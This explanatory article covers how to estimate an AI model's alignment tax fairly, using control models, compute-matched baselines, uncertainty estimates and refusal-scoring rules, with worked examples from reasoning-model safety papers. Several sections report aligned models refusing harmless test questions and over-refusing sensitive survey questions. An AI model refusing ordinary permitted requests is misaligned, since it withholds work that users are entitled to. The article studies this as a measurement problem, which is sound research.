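# How to estimate an alignment tax fairly: controls, checkpoints, benchmarks, uncertainty and reporting

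## What an alignment tax is and why a before-and-after score misleads

An alignment tax is the capability an AI model loses because its developers aligned it, which in practice means training it to follow people's intentions and refuse harmful requests. If training a chatbot to refuse requests for poison recipes also makes it fail algebra problems it used to solve, the lost algebra ability is the tax. Its size matters because a large tax gives companies a reason to skip alignment or do less of it. Researchers usually estimate the tax by testing a model before and after alignment training and subtracting the second score from the first. That difference includes the effects of every change made to the model between the two tests, not just alignment.

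### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. A pretrained model can continue any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully, so developers then put it through a much shorter phase called post-training.

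One form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a separate reward model that predicts how much people will like a response. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model, training the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

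Some recent models also go through reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "large reasoning models" for language models that write out their intermediate steps, the chain of thought, before giving a final answer.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For instance, GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and MATH500 has 500 hard mathematics problems.

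### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's earliest citation for *alignment tax* is a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment." Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, had argued that an aligned AI would take longer to build, because it needs extra code and extra testing and its builders cannot always take the fastest route. Christiano, by contrast, was talking about a gap in competence.

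Both meanings are still in use. The definition on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI alignment, covers developer time, computing power and lost performance. It also describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With a maximal tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. For the cases in between, Christiano suggests either persuading companies and governments to pay the tax or doing research to reduce it.

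In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. Leike roughly guesses that the development tax for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by applying RLHF to GPT-3, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time Leike was writing.

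The performance tax a developer can accept depends on what the model is for. Leike thinks that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch easily. He thinks a tax of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. He also notes that the tax can be negative, meaning that alignment improved the model, and that standard benchmarks miss some of the improvement. For example, human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from OpenAI's users.

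Only the performance tax shows up in benchmark scores, and "alignment tax" has that narrower meaning from here on. A positive number is a loss and a negative number a gain. (Leike would rather express the loss as the extra computation that an aligned model needs to get its old score back.)

### The usual formula

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the standard estimate in one line:

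tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here θ_pre stands for the model's parameters before safety training, θ_safe for its parameters afterwards, and Φ for the score on a fixed set of tests. In one run, they fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 67.28 to 57.12, a tax of 10.16 points. The tax was 1.07 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and −1.68 on GPQA, where the model did slightly better after safety training.

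The formula labels the starting model as pretrained, but the models in these experiments have "Instruct" in their names because their makers had already post-trained them. The subtraction therefore measures the performance lost in a further round of safety training, not any lost in earlier rounds. Sun, Zhang and colleagues propose a mechanism for part of the loss, list several other possible sources (data curation, how readily the model refuses, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks), and name stronger compute-matched baselines as future work.

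In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group, define the tax for reasoning models less cautiously. They use the same subtraction but record a tax of zero if the score rises. They add that this definition "directly attributes" the loss to safety alignment, but a definition that only specifies which two scores to subtract can't establish what made them differ.

The same paper contains a better measure, though only for a single step of training. Its method trains on safety data and reasoning data together. To measure how much the safety data reduces performance, it compares the model after a mixed step with the model as it would be after a step on the reasoning data alone. Suppose the reasoning-only step would raise a score from 60 to 62 and the mixed step raises it to 61, though these changes are far too large for one real step. The before-and-after formula gives a tax of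 zero because the score didn't fall. The other measure gives a tax of one point because the safety data halved the gain. The two measures compare the aligned model with different models, so more testing would not make them agree.

### One published tax in full

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the phrase "safety tax" for reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. Reasoning training seems to undo some of a model's safety. The chat model Qwen-32B-instruct gave harmful answers to 16.70% of 1,000 harmful questions, while s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it, gave harmful answers to 60.40%. Huang and colleagues asked whether alignment training could repair this without damaging the reasoning. Earlier work had suggested that it could, and had even reported gains on some benchmarks.

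They took the finished s1.1-32B and fine-tuned all of its parameters with SFT on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times (five epochs). They did this twice, starting afresh each time, with different data:

- DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, gives every harmful question the same one-line chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- SafeChain, from which they drew 1,000 examples, has long and varied chains of thought. A larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, wrote them.

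The DirectRefusal run took about ten minutes on eight H200 processors, and the SafeChain run took about fifteen. Huang and colleagues then tested the models on GPQA, MATH500 and AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 unseen questions from the BeaverTails dataset and used a separate classifier to identify harmful answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
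|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct (chat model) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B (before alignment) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

The average fell from 63.40 to 32.49 after DirectRefusal and to 56.31 after SafeChain, so the published taxes are 30.91 and 7.09 points. After ten minutes of DirectRefusal training, the model scored lower on these tests than the chat model had before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA part with two more reasoning models that share the same Qwen ancestor. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek32B's score by 15.16 points and LIMO32B's by 14.64, while SafeChain lowered them by 1.01 and 8.08. They conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between reasoning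 and safety when developers train for one and then the other, but that reinforcement learning, which they did not try, might give a different result.

### What the subtraction contains

s1.1-32B received more training in those ten minutes. The training was SFT on a narrow set of short texts unlike anything the model would have written. The texts were about refusing harmful requests. Chance also came in through the random order of the examples and the small number of test questions. Any of these factors could have moved the score on its own, and the 30.91 is their combined effect.

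Separating them takes more models, all trained from the same saved model as the aligned one. That common starting point is the branch checkpoint. One extra model is the continued-pretraining baseline: the branch checkpoint trained further on ordinary pretraining text, with as much computation as the alignment run used. Another is the placebo control, which comes from fine-tuning the branch checkpoint on harmless data that matches the alignment data in size, length, format and source. Write B for the score of the branch checkpoint, C for the continued-pretraining baseline, P for the placebo control and A for the aligned model, each averaged over many repetitions. The difference that a single experiment measures is then

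measured before − measured after = (B − C) + (C − P) + (P − A) + chance

The equation always holds because C and P cancel. The first bracket is the effect of more training, the second is the effect of fine-tuning on any data of that kind, and the third is the effect of the alignment content. Repeating the training with different random seeds and testing on enough questions shows how large the chance term is likely to be.

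The before-and-after tax can differ widely from the part due to alignment content, as in two invented examples. In the first, the branch checkpoint scores 60, the continued-pretraining baseline 62, the placebo control 54 and the aligned model 52. Leaving chance aside, the before-and-after tax is 8 points, made up of −2 for more training, 8 for fine-tuning and 2 for alignment content. In the second, the four scores are 60, 64, 61 and 59. The alignment content still lowers the score by 2 points, but the before-and-after tax is 1 point, so a paper on this model would report almost no tax, while a paper on the first would report a heavy one.

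The **more training** bracket is usually negative, because a model that keeps training on good text tends to improve, so a before-and-after score understates what the developer gave up. The effect is probably tiny for a ten-minute run, but it matters more when alignment takes up a serious share of the computing budget. A developer also wouldn't naturally spend that time on more pretraining text for a model like s1.1-32B, which has already gone through reasoning training. A capability-only control, which runs the same post-training pipeline with ordinary task data in place of the alignment data, fits better there. The reasoning-only step in *SAVeR²* is a small version of this control.

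**Fine-tuning on any data.** Huang and colleagues trained no placebo control, so their table doesn't isolate this bracket. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it is large. Fine-tuning a smaller relative, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal cut its average over four reasoning benchmarks from 57.8 to 18.5. When s1.1-7B first rewrote the DirectRefusal examples in its own words, fine-tuning the original model on them cut the average only to 48.7. Safety hardly differed. The two fine-tuned models responded safely to 99.5% and 96.3% of harmful prompts, up from 38.3% before any alignment. About 30 of the 39 lost points therefore came from how the examples were written.

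That experiment has limits. Rewriting may have lengthened the one-line chain of thought as well as changing its style, and both datasets still teach refusal, so neither is a placebo. The gain from rewriting also varied, from 21.2 points on a second safety dataset to 3.4 on a third. The training recipe mattered too. When Xie and colleagues trained on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples with QLoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, the average was 59.2, a tax of −1.4, and 98.7% of responses were safe.

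Most readers take "tax" to mean the loss caused by **alignment content**, but some of Huang and colleagues' results are hard to attribute to that content. After SafeChain training, LIMO32B scored 8.08 points lower on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.50% to 30.50%. The model became no safer on that measure, so added safety cannot explain the lost points.

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised s1.1-7B's safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%. Its reasoning accuracy kept falling as they added more examples, from 56.6% with 100 to 16.4% with 600. Most of the increase in refusals came before most of the loss in accuracy. This evidence is limited because they give no reasoning score for the ten-example model, and that model may be refusing crudely. It answered only about half of the questions on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

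Part of a measured tax may be due to chance. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the drop from 40.00 to 30.00 after SafeChain is a difference of three problems. The average weights the three benchmarks equally, so those three problems account for 3.33 of the 7.09 points of tax. Huang and colleagues report one figure for each model and benchmark, without repeated runs.

Recording gains as zero, as *SAVeR²* does, adds an upward bias. Suppose an alignment method has a true tax of zero, and the measured difference is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. Half of the time the measurement shows a loss, which counts, and half of the time it shows a gain, which the rule turns into zero. The average measured tax over many experiments is then about 1.2 points (the standard deviation divided by √(2π)).

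Xie and colleagues, with Huang as second author, partly repeated the running example by aligning s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal, and their results give some idea of how much these figures vary. On GPQA the taxes were close, at 23.24 points in Huang and colleagues' paper and 24.7 in Xie and colleagues'. On AIME24 the model scored 40.00 before alignment in one paper and 26.7 in the other. On MATH500 the starting scores were nearly equal, at 91.60 and 92.6, but after alignment Huang and colleagues measured 48.80 and Xie and colleagues 74.4, so the tax was 42.80 points in the first paper and 18.2 in the second.

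Chance can shift a score on 500 questions by a few points, but hardly by 25. The rest of the gap must come from the training runs or from how the two groups tested. Xie and colleagues, for example, cut answers off at 5,000 tokens and used another language model to grade them. The gap between the two MATH500 taxes is larger than the loss after SafeChain on any benchmark in the original table.

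## Choosing what to estimate and in what unit

The two groups that aligned s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal at least estimated the same quantity. In other published work, people use "alignment tax" for three different quantities: the performance lost through all of post-training compared with the pretrained model, the performance lost through the alignment part of post-training, and the performance lost by using one alignment method instead of another that aligns the model equally well. Each needs its own control. The table calculates all three for a hypothetical model that scores 70 after post-training.

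| Question | Control | Control's score | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does all of post-training cost? | Pretrained model, or the continued-pretraining baseline | 50 | −20 |
| What does the alignment part cost? | Capability-only control | 73 | 3 |
| What does this method cost compared with another? | Model aligned equally well by the other method | 71 | 1 |

### Matching the control to the question

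Comparing a finished model with its pretrained ancestor often gives a large negative tax. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much extra pretraining would match the gains from various later techniques. It estimates that InstructGPT's fine-tuning was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute for following instructions and more than 130 times on some other language benchmarks, but gave no gain on many. This comparison helps a buyer choose between the pretrained and finished models, but it doesn't measure the alignment tax, because the same training also taught the model to answer questions at all.

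The answer also depends on how testers prompt the pretrained model. By the same estimates, putting a few solved examples in the prompt improved performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, as much as using more than 26 times the training compute. A pretrained control tested without examples would therefore look much weaker than it is. The choice between the pretrained model and the continued-pretraining baseline matters less when post-training uses little compute, as with InstructGPT, where it took about 0.31% of the training compute.

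Measuring the effect of alignment alone requires a capability-only control or, if alignment was a separate final round, as it was for s1.1-32B, a placebo control. Outsiders rarely have the developer's pipeline, so *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used an easier method, comparing four finished models with "abliterated" copies, whose weights were edited to cancel the internal direction that drives refusal. A judge model picked the more helpful of each pair of answers.

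This substitute measures only part of the alignment tax. If safety training also made a model worse at algebra, both copies would have that damage and the comparison would not show it. As a check, Yoon and colleagues also repeated the safety training from scratch on matched checkpoints, which is closer to a true control.

Comparing two methods' taxes fairly requires equal alignment. On s1.1-32B, SafeChain had a much smaller tax than DirectRefusal but left far more harmful answers. SafeChain may reduce capability less at the same level of alignment, or its tax may be smaller only because it aligned the model less. To find out, an experimenter would train the model with each method at several strengths and compare capability where the alignment measures match. Yoon and colleagues found a similar problem across languages. Qwen3 had a small safety tax in some languages other than English because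 its safety training hardly took effect in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made a matched comparison on a related problem: removing medical text from pretraining data, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. They used two filters, one that removed single tokens and one that removed whole documents. They varied the strictness of each so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering.

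### Benchmark points

The simplest unit is the difference between two benchmark scores. It is easy to compute and check, but the same one-point drop means different things at different scores. A fall from 92% to 91% raises the number of wrong answers by 12.5%, while a fall from 52% to 51% raises it by about 2%. Guessing also compresses the scale of multiple-choice tests, which chance-adjusted accuracy corrects for. An average over several benchmarks therefore combines points that may represent quite different losses of ability.

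### Extra inference compute

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike prefers to measure the tax as extra computation at inference, when the model is answering questions. If the aligned model needs T% more computation to match its score before alignment, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computation is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and some procedure picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 has a 100% tax. For a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%.

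The 40% tax is right if the model answers every task once and then writes four more answers for the difficult tenth, for a total of 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 answers per task. If the first attempt is one of the four, the total is 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 and the tax is 30%. Leike's 100% for best-of-2 includes the first attempt as one of the two answers. If the model wrote two more answers after the first, the tax would be 200%.

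Converting points into inference compute requires an assumption about how answers vary. Suppose alignment lowers a score from 60% to 50% and, unrealistically, that the aligned model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Two independent answers then include a correct one 75% of the time. Using best-of-2 on 40% of the questions restores the average, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 75 = 60, so the 10-point tax is equivalent to a 40% inference tax.

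All of this depends on having a way to pick the best answer. If the pick is random, the score stays at 50% however many answers the model writes. Picking also takes compute. In one technique from Davidson and colleagues' survey, a separate verifier rates 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem, and inference uses 200 times as much compute as it would for a single answer. If rating an answer takes as much compute as writing it, best-of-2 uses four times the compute of a single answer, a 300% tax.

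Some losses are infinite when measured in inference compute. A model that has entirely lost a skill gets every sample wrong, whereas one that has become less reliable recovers after a few samples. This difference matters for models fine-tuned on off-model data (text that another model wrote). Inference compute also captures extra token use, which points don't. If alignment makes a reasoning model write twice as many tokens to reach the same score, the tax is zero in points and 100% in inference compute.

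### Equivalent training compute

The loss can also be expressed as wasted training compute. To measure this, the experimenter trains the control with several amounts of compute, plots score against compute, and finds the amount at which the control would match the aligned model's score.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the control gains 3 points with each doubling of training compute and the aligned model scores 1 point below it. One point is a third of a doubling, so the control would score that low with 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.79 of the compute, and the tax is about 21% of training compute. In general, for a tax of t points and a gain of s points per doubling,

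share of training compute lost = 1 − 2^(−t/s)

Regaining the lost point would take 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 times the compute, so the same loss could also be reported as 26%. The slope of score against compute matters even more. At 6 points per doubling of compute, the share of compute lost is 11%, and at 1.5 points it is 37%. On a nearly saturated benchmark, where more compute hardly raises the score, a tiny difference that may be due to chance becomes a very large tax.

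Davidson and colleagues do this conversion in the other direction. They take a model trained with compute C, measure its performance after a technique has improved it, and estimate the training compute C′ needed to reach that performance without the technique. They call the ratio C′/C the compute-equivalent gain. For a tax, the ratio is below 1 (0.79 in the example above).

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and often could only set a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on maths benchmarks. They estimate that GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks is equivalent to more than 20 times the compute. Similarly, if a control trained with half the compute outscores the aligned model, the tax is more than 50%. They caution that a gain equivalent to five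 times the compute on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra pretraining improves almost everything, while most techniques help with a narrower range of tasks. Likewise, a 21% tax on one benchmark doesn't mean that the developer lost a fifth of the whole training run.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report an actual "compute penalty" for a change to pretraining. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia in such a way that most of what it learned from biology articles went into a small reserved set of parameters, which they then set to zero. For the control they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted the curve

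loss = α × C^(−β)

where loss measures how badly a model predicts text, C is training compute, and α and β are constants that they fitted separately for each group of topics. Small differences in loss can mean a lot of compute. If β were 0.1, a loss 1% above the control's would correspond to 1.01^(−10) ≈ 0.905 of its compute, a tax of about 9.5%.

Their method lost the equivalent of 99% of the compute on biology, 38% on neighbouring topics such as medicine and chemistry, and 5% on general knowledge (6% elsewhere in the paper). The loss on biology is the purpose of the method, so only the other two figures are taxes. Similarly, Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model had a slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text, against about 30 times with document filtering, but these slowdowns measure how well each method removed medical knowledge.

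Two simple filters in the same experiment had negative penalties on general knowledge. The penalty was −10% for removing only biology articles and −15% for removing the neighbouring topics as well. Shilov and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so the filtered models trained on more general text in place of the removed articles. However, the stricter filter had a 67% penalty on the neighbouring topics.

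These experiments measure loss on small models, and few groups could afford a series of controls at the scale of a commercial system. For a model that has gone through post-training, each control should go through the capability-only version of the same post-training. Otherwise the curve compares models that can follow the test's instructions with models that can't.

A company pricing a product will care most about inference compute, because it pays for inference on every request. Training compute is more useful for comparing a tax with progress in pretraining. Converting points into either unit adds assumptions, so a paper should report the points alongside the converted figure.

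### When the model refuses a harmless question

An aligned model sometimes refuses a harmless test question. Testers can count the refusal as a wrong answer, or leave the question out and report refusals separately. The choice can change the sign of the tax. Suppose a control answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the aligned model refuses 80 of the 1,000. If the 80 are typical questions and the aligned model gets 644 of the other 920 right, it scores 64.4% with refusals counted as wrong and 70% with them left out. If the control got all 80 wrong and the aligned model gets 700 of the other 920 right, the aligned model scores 70% and 76.1%, respectively.

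| Scoring rule | Tax if refused questions are typical | Tax if the control got them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal is a wrong answer | 5.6 | 0 |
| Each model's accuracy on the questions it answered | 0 | −6.1 |
| Plus one if correct, minus one if wrong, zero for a refusal | 3.2 | −8.0 |
| Both models' accuracy on the questions both answered | 0 | 0 |

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that uses the plus-and-minus rule and is scored from −100 to 100. A model scores higher if it declines questions it would get wrong, which is sensible for measuring honesty about ignorance but confusing in a capability tax.

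Figures in *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) show that the sign of an alignment tax can depend on whether refusals are counted. The researchers asked models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its closeness to what people there had told pollsters. The model OLMo-32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its scores on the questions it answered were 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667. From SFT to the last stage, the tax is −0.068 on answered questions. If refusals count as zero, the score falls from roughly 0.543 to 0.429, a tax of 0.114.

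Zahraei and colleagues argue that the refusing models still had the knowledge. Across models, the probabilities they assigned to the answer options when they refused matched the surveys slightly better (0.718) than the answers they gave freely (0.690). This supports counting refusals separately from lost ability, though the evidence covers only 29 sensitive questions. Their "safety tax" is the difference between refusal rates on sensitive questions (23.9%) and benign ones (12.4%), so it measures something different from Huang and colleagues' safety tax.

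Commercial evaluators have also had to choose how to score requests that trip a model's safety filters. When this happens with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index with this fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the fallback handled about 8% of the tasks, and another evaluator, Vals AI, published one set of scores with fallback answers and another that counted refusals as failures. The natural control is Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the extra filters, but Anthropic did not release it publicly, so outsiders couldn't measure the filters' effect. Customers also still pay for rerouted requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and scores with fallback don't show that cost.

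Refusing a harmless question is a failure to someone deciding whether to use a model, and Leike treats the refusal of legitimate uses as a performance tax. Refusals are a separate matter when the question is whether training damaged a skill. It is best to publish the score with refusals counted as wrong answers, the refusal rate, and a comparison on the questions both models answered.

Testers should also count refusals separately from missing final answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), safety training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered the number of correct answers on 200 maths problems from 186 to 176. The retrained model failed on 16 problems that the original had solved, and on 15 of them it gave no final answer that the checking program could read. At least part of the 5-point tax therefore came from unfinished answers.

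Counting refusals misses answers that address the question but give less useful information. Yoon and colleagues used harmless questions that sound risky, because ordinary benchmarks rarely trigger a model's safety training. On the hardest set, refusals accounted for most of the alignment tax. On the two easier sets, differences in refusal were much smaller than the tax and often near zero. Where both copies of the model answered, the judge's preferences depended mainly on how usable and complete the information was.

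## Continued pretraining with the same compute as a baseline

Compute that a developer spends on alignment could have gone into more pretraining, and the continued-pretraining baseline is the model the developer would have had in that case. An experimenter builds it in four steps:

1. Add up the compute that the aligned arm used after the branch checkpoint.
2. Make a second copy of the branch checkpoint.
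3. Train the copy on ordinary pretraining text until it has used the same amount of compute.
4. Test both models on the same questions with the same prompts.

### Keeping a ledger of alignment compute

Researchers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. A language model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to process one token. Training on that token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, because it adds a backward pass that computes how to adjust each parameter. The compute for either SFT or pretraining is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens.

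Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining because it processes each token several times. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count GRPO's compute the same way. Per parameter and token, generating the response takes 2 FLOP and the training update takes 6. Running a frozen reference copy of the model, which keeps the trained one from drifting too far, takes another 2. The total is 10 FLOP, or 8 without the reference copy. Pretraining takes 6, so a token of reinforcement learning with the reference copy takes as much compute as 1⅔ tokens of pretraining.

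Neither formula includes the reward model that RLHF needs, which adds about 2 FLOP per reward-model parameter for each token it scores and 6 for each token it is trained on. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides a fixed compute budget among generating responses, updating the model and computing rewards. When a program checked the answers, nearly all of the budget went to responses and updates, but a learned reward model took a noticeable share.

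Here is a ledger for a hypothetical RLHF run with a reward model as large as the model being aligned.

| Work | Tokens | FLOP per parameter per token | Pretraining tokens for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 300 million | 6 | 300 million |
| Training the reward model | 200 million | 6 | 200 million |
| Writing responses | 3 billion | 2 | 1 billion |
| Scoring responses | 3 billion | 2 | 1 billion |
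| Running the reference copy | 3 billion | 2 | 1 billion |
| Updating the model | 3 billion | 6 | 3 billion |
| Total | | | 6.5 billion |

If pretraining used a trillion tokens, the baseline needs another 6.5 billion, or 0.65%.

Token counts should come from training logs. Zhang and colleagues assumed the maximum of 2,048 tokens for every prompt and answer, so if the answers were shorter, their reinforcement learning runs used less compute than the nominal budget. Shen and colleagues used the actual lengths for reinforcement learning. For SFT they also counted padding, the blank tokens added to short examples, which is reasonable because the hardware processes those too.

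If another model wrote the alignment data, the compute it used should be counted as well. Trial runs are harder to account for. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies. Much of the rest went to experiments and to models that the companies never released. Alignment teams presumably run many experiments too, but so do pretraining teams, so it is simplest to leave trial runs out for both and count them in Leike's development tax.

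### Matching tokens, FLOP, steps or cost

In the example above, matching on FLOP gives the baseline 6.5 billion tokens. Matching on tokens would give it only 3.3 billion, the same number the aligned model trained on, and therefore about half the compute.

Matching on optimizer steps (parameter updates) is much worse, because a step of reinforcement learning usually takes far more compute than a step of pretraining. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the compute for 20 billion pretraining tokens was enough for either 38,147 steps of continued pretraining or 954 steps of reinforcement learning. A baseline that stopped after 954 steps would have received a fortieth of the compute.

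A FLOP costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining because processors are idle for more of the time. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining and SFT run at 15–35% of a processor's peak speed and reinforcement learning at 5–20%, though their appendix gives a lower range of 1–10% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of 25% and 12.5%, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs twice as much as one of pretraining. Reinforcement learning accounts for 6 billion of the 6.5 billion tokens in the ledger, so the same money would have bought 12.5 billion tokens of pretraining.

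Matching FLOP is the better default for published work, because other researchers can check it without knowing the hardware. A company deciding how to spend its own budget should match cost.

### Choosing the text and restarting the training

"Ordinary text" should mean new documents from the mixture that the developer was using just before the branch, because the mixture can affect benchmark scores. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) finished pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which used longer and higher-quality documents and included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the format of the tests. A baseline that went back to plain web text might lose some of that familiarity, while one that trained on many more such questions might score higher without any gain in knowledge. Zhang and colleagues used harder problems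 in their continued pretraining than before, but kept 20% of it at the original range of difficulty so that the model would not forget the easier ones.

Restarting pretraining can also go wrong. Developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, towards the end of pretraining. The optimizer, the algorithm that makes the updates, keeps running averages for every parameter, and these are lost if the developer saved only the model. Zhang and colleagues had lowered the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of pretraining. When they restarted, they raised it gradually to 1 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the rate at which pretraining had ended, over the first 15% of steps, compared with 5% in the original run.

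A higher learning rate can improve the results of a long run, but it often makes the model worse at first. If a short baseline run ends before the model recovers, the baseline will score too low and the tax will look smaller than it is. Loading the saved optimizer averages and keeping the final learning rate is safer for short runs. The experimenter should then check that the baseline predicts unseen ordinary text at least as well as the branch checkpoint does. If it doesn't, the restart probably damaged the model.

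A developer who plans ahead can avoid the restart. In the example above, the aligned arm would branch from a checkpoint saved 6.5 billion tokens before the end of pretraining, and the finished pretrained model would be the baseline.

### When the extra pretraining is large enough to matter

A continued-pretraining baseline is pointless for the DirectRefusal run on s1.1-32B. Assuming 500 tokens per example, the run's five epochs over 1,000 examples processed 2.5 million tokens. Continuing pretraining for that many tokens would add only 0.00025% to a trillion tokens of pretraining. It would take fewer than five steps with the batches of about 512,000 tokens that Zhang and colleagues used for pretraining.

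The conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed length. The longer SafeChain run took about fifteen minutes on eight H200 processors, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They would have done at most about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough to pretrain a 32-billion-parameter model on 37 million tokens, or 0.004% of a trillion. The branch checkpoint can therefore be used in place of the continued-pretraining baseline for both runs.

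For larger amounts of compute, a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 gives a rough answer. People usually call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model trained in the same work:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were, and A, B, α and β are constants. Continued pretraining reduces only the last term.

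The constants need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a plot in the original paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. They got β = 0.3658 and B = 2,085, compared with the original 0.2849 and 411. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues also round β to 0.28, which alone makes the last term about 14% too large at a trillion tokens.

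With the unrounded original constants, the last term at a trillion tokens is 410.7 / (10¹²)^0.2849 ≈ 0.157. Training on 1% more tokens multiplies it by 1.01^(−0.2849) ≈ 0.9972, so the loss falls by about 0.0004. The table repeats this calculation for other amounts of extra tokens. Its last column uses the earlier example's hypothetical gain of 3 benchmark points per doubling of training compute.

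| Extra text after a trillion tokens | Fall in loss, original constants | Fall in loss, refitted constants | Gain in benchmark points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens (0.00025%) | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |
| 10 billion tokens (1%) | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| 100 billion tokens (10%) | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.4 |
| 1 trillion tokens (100%) | 0.028 | 0.019 | 3 |

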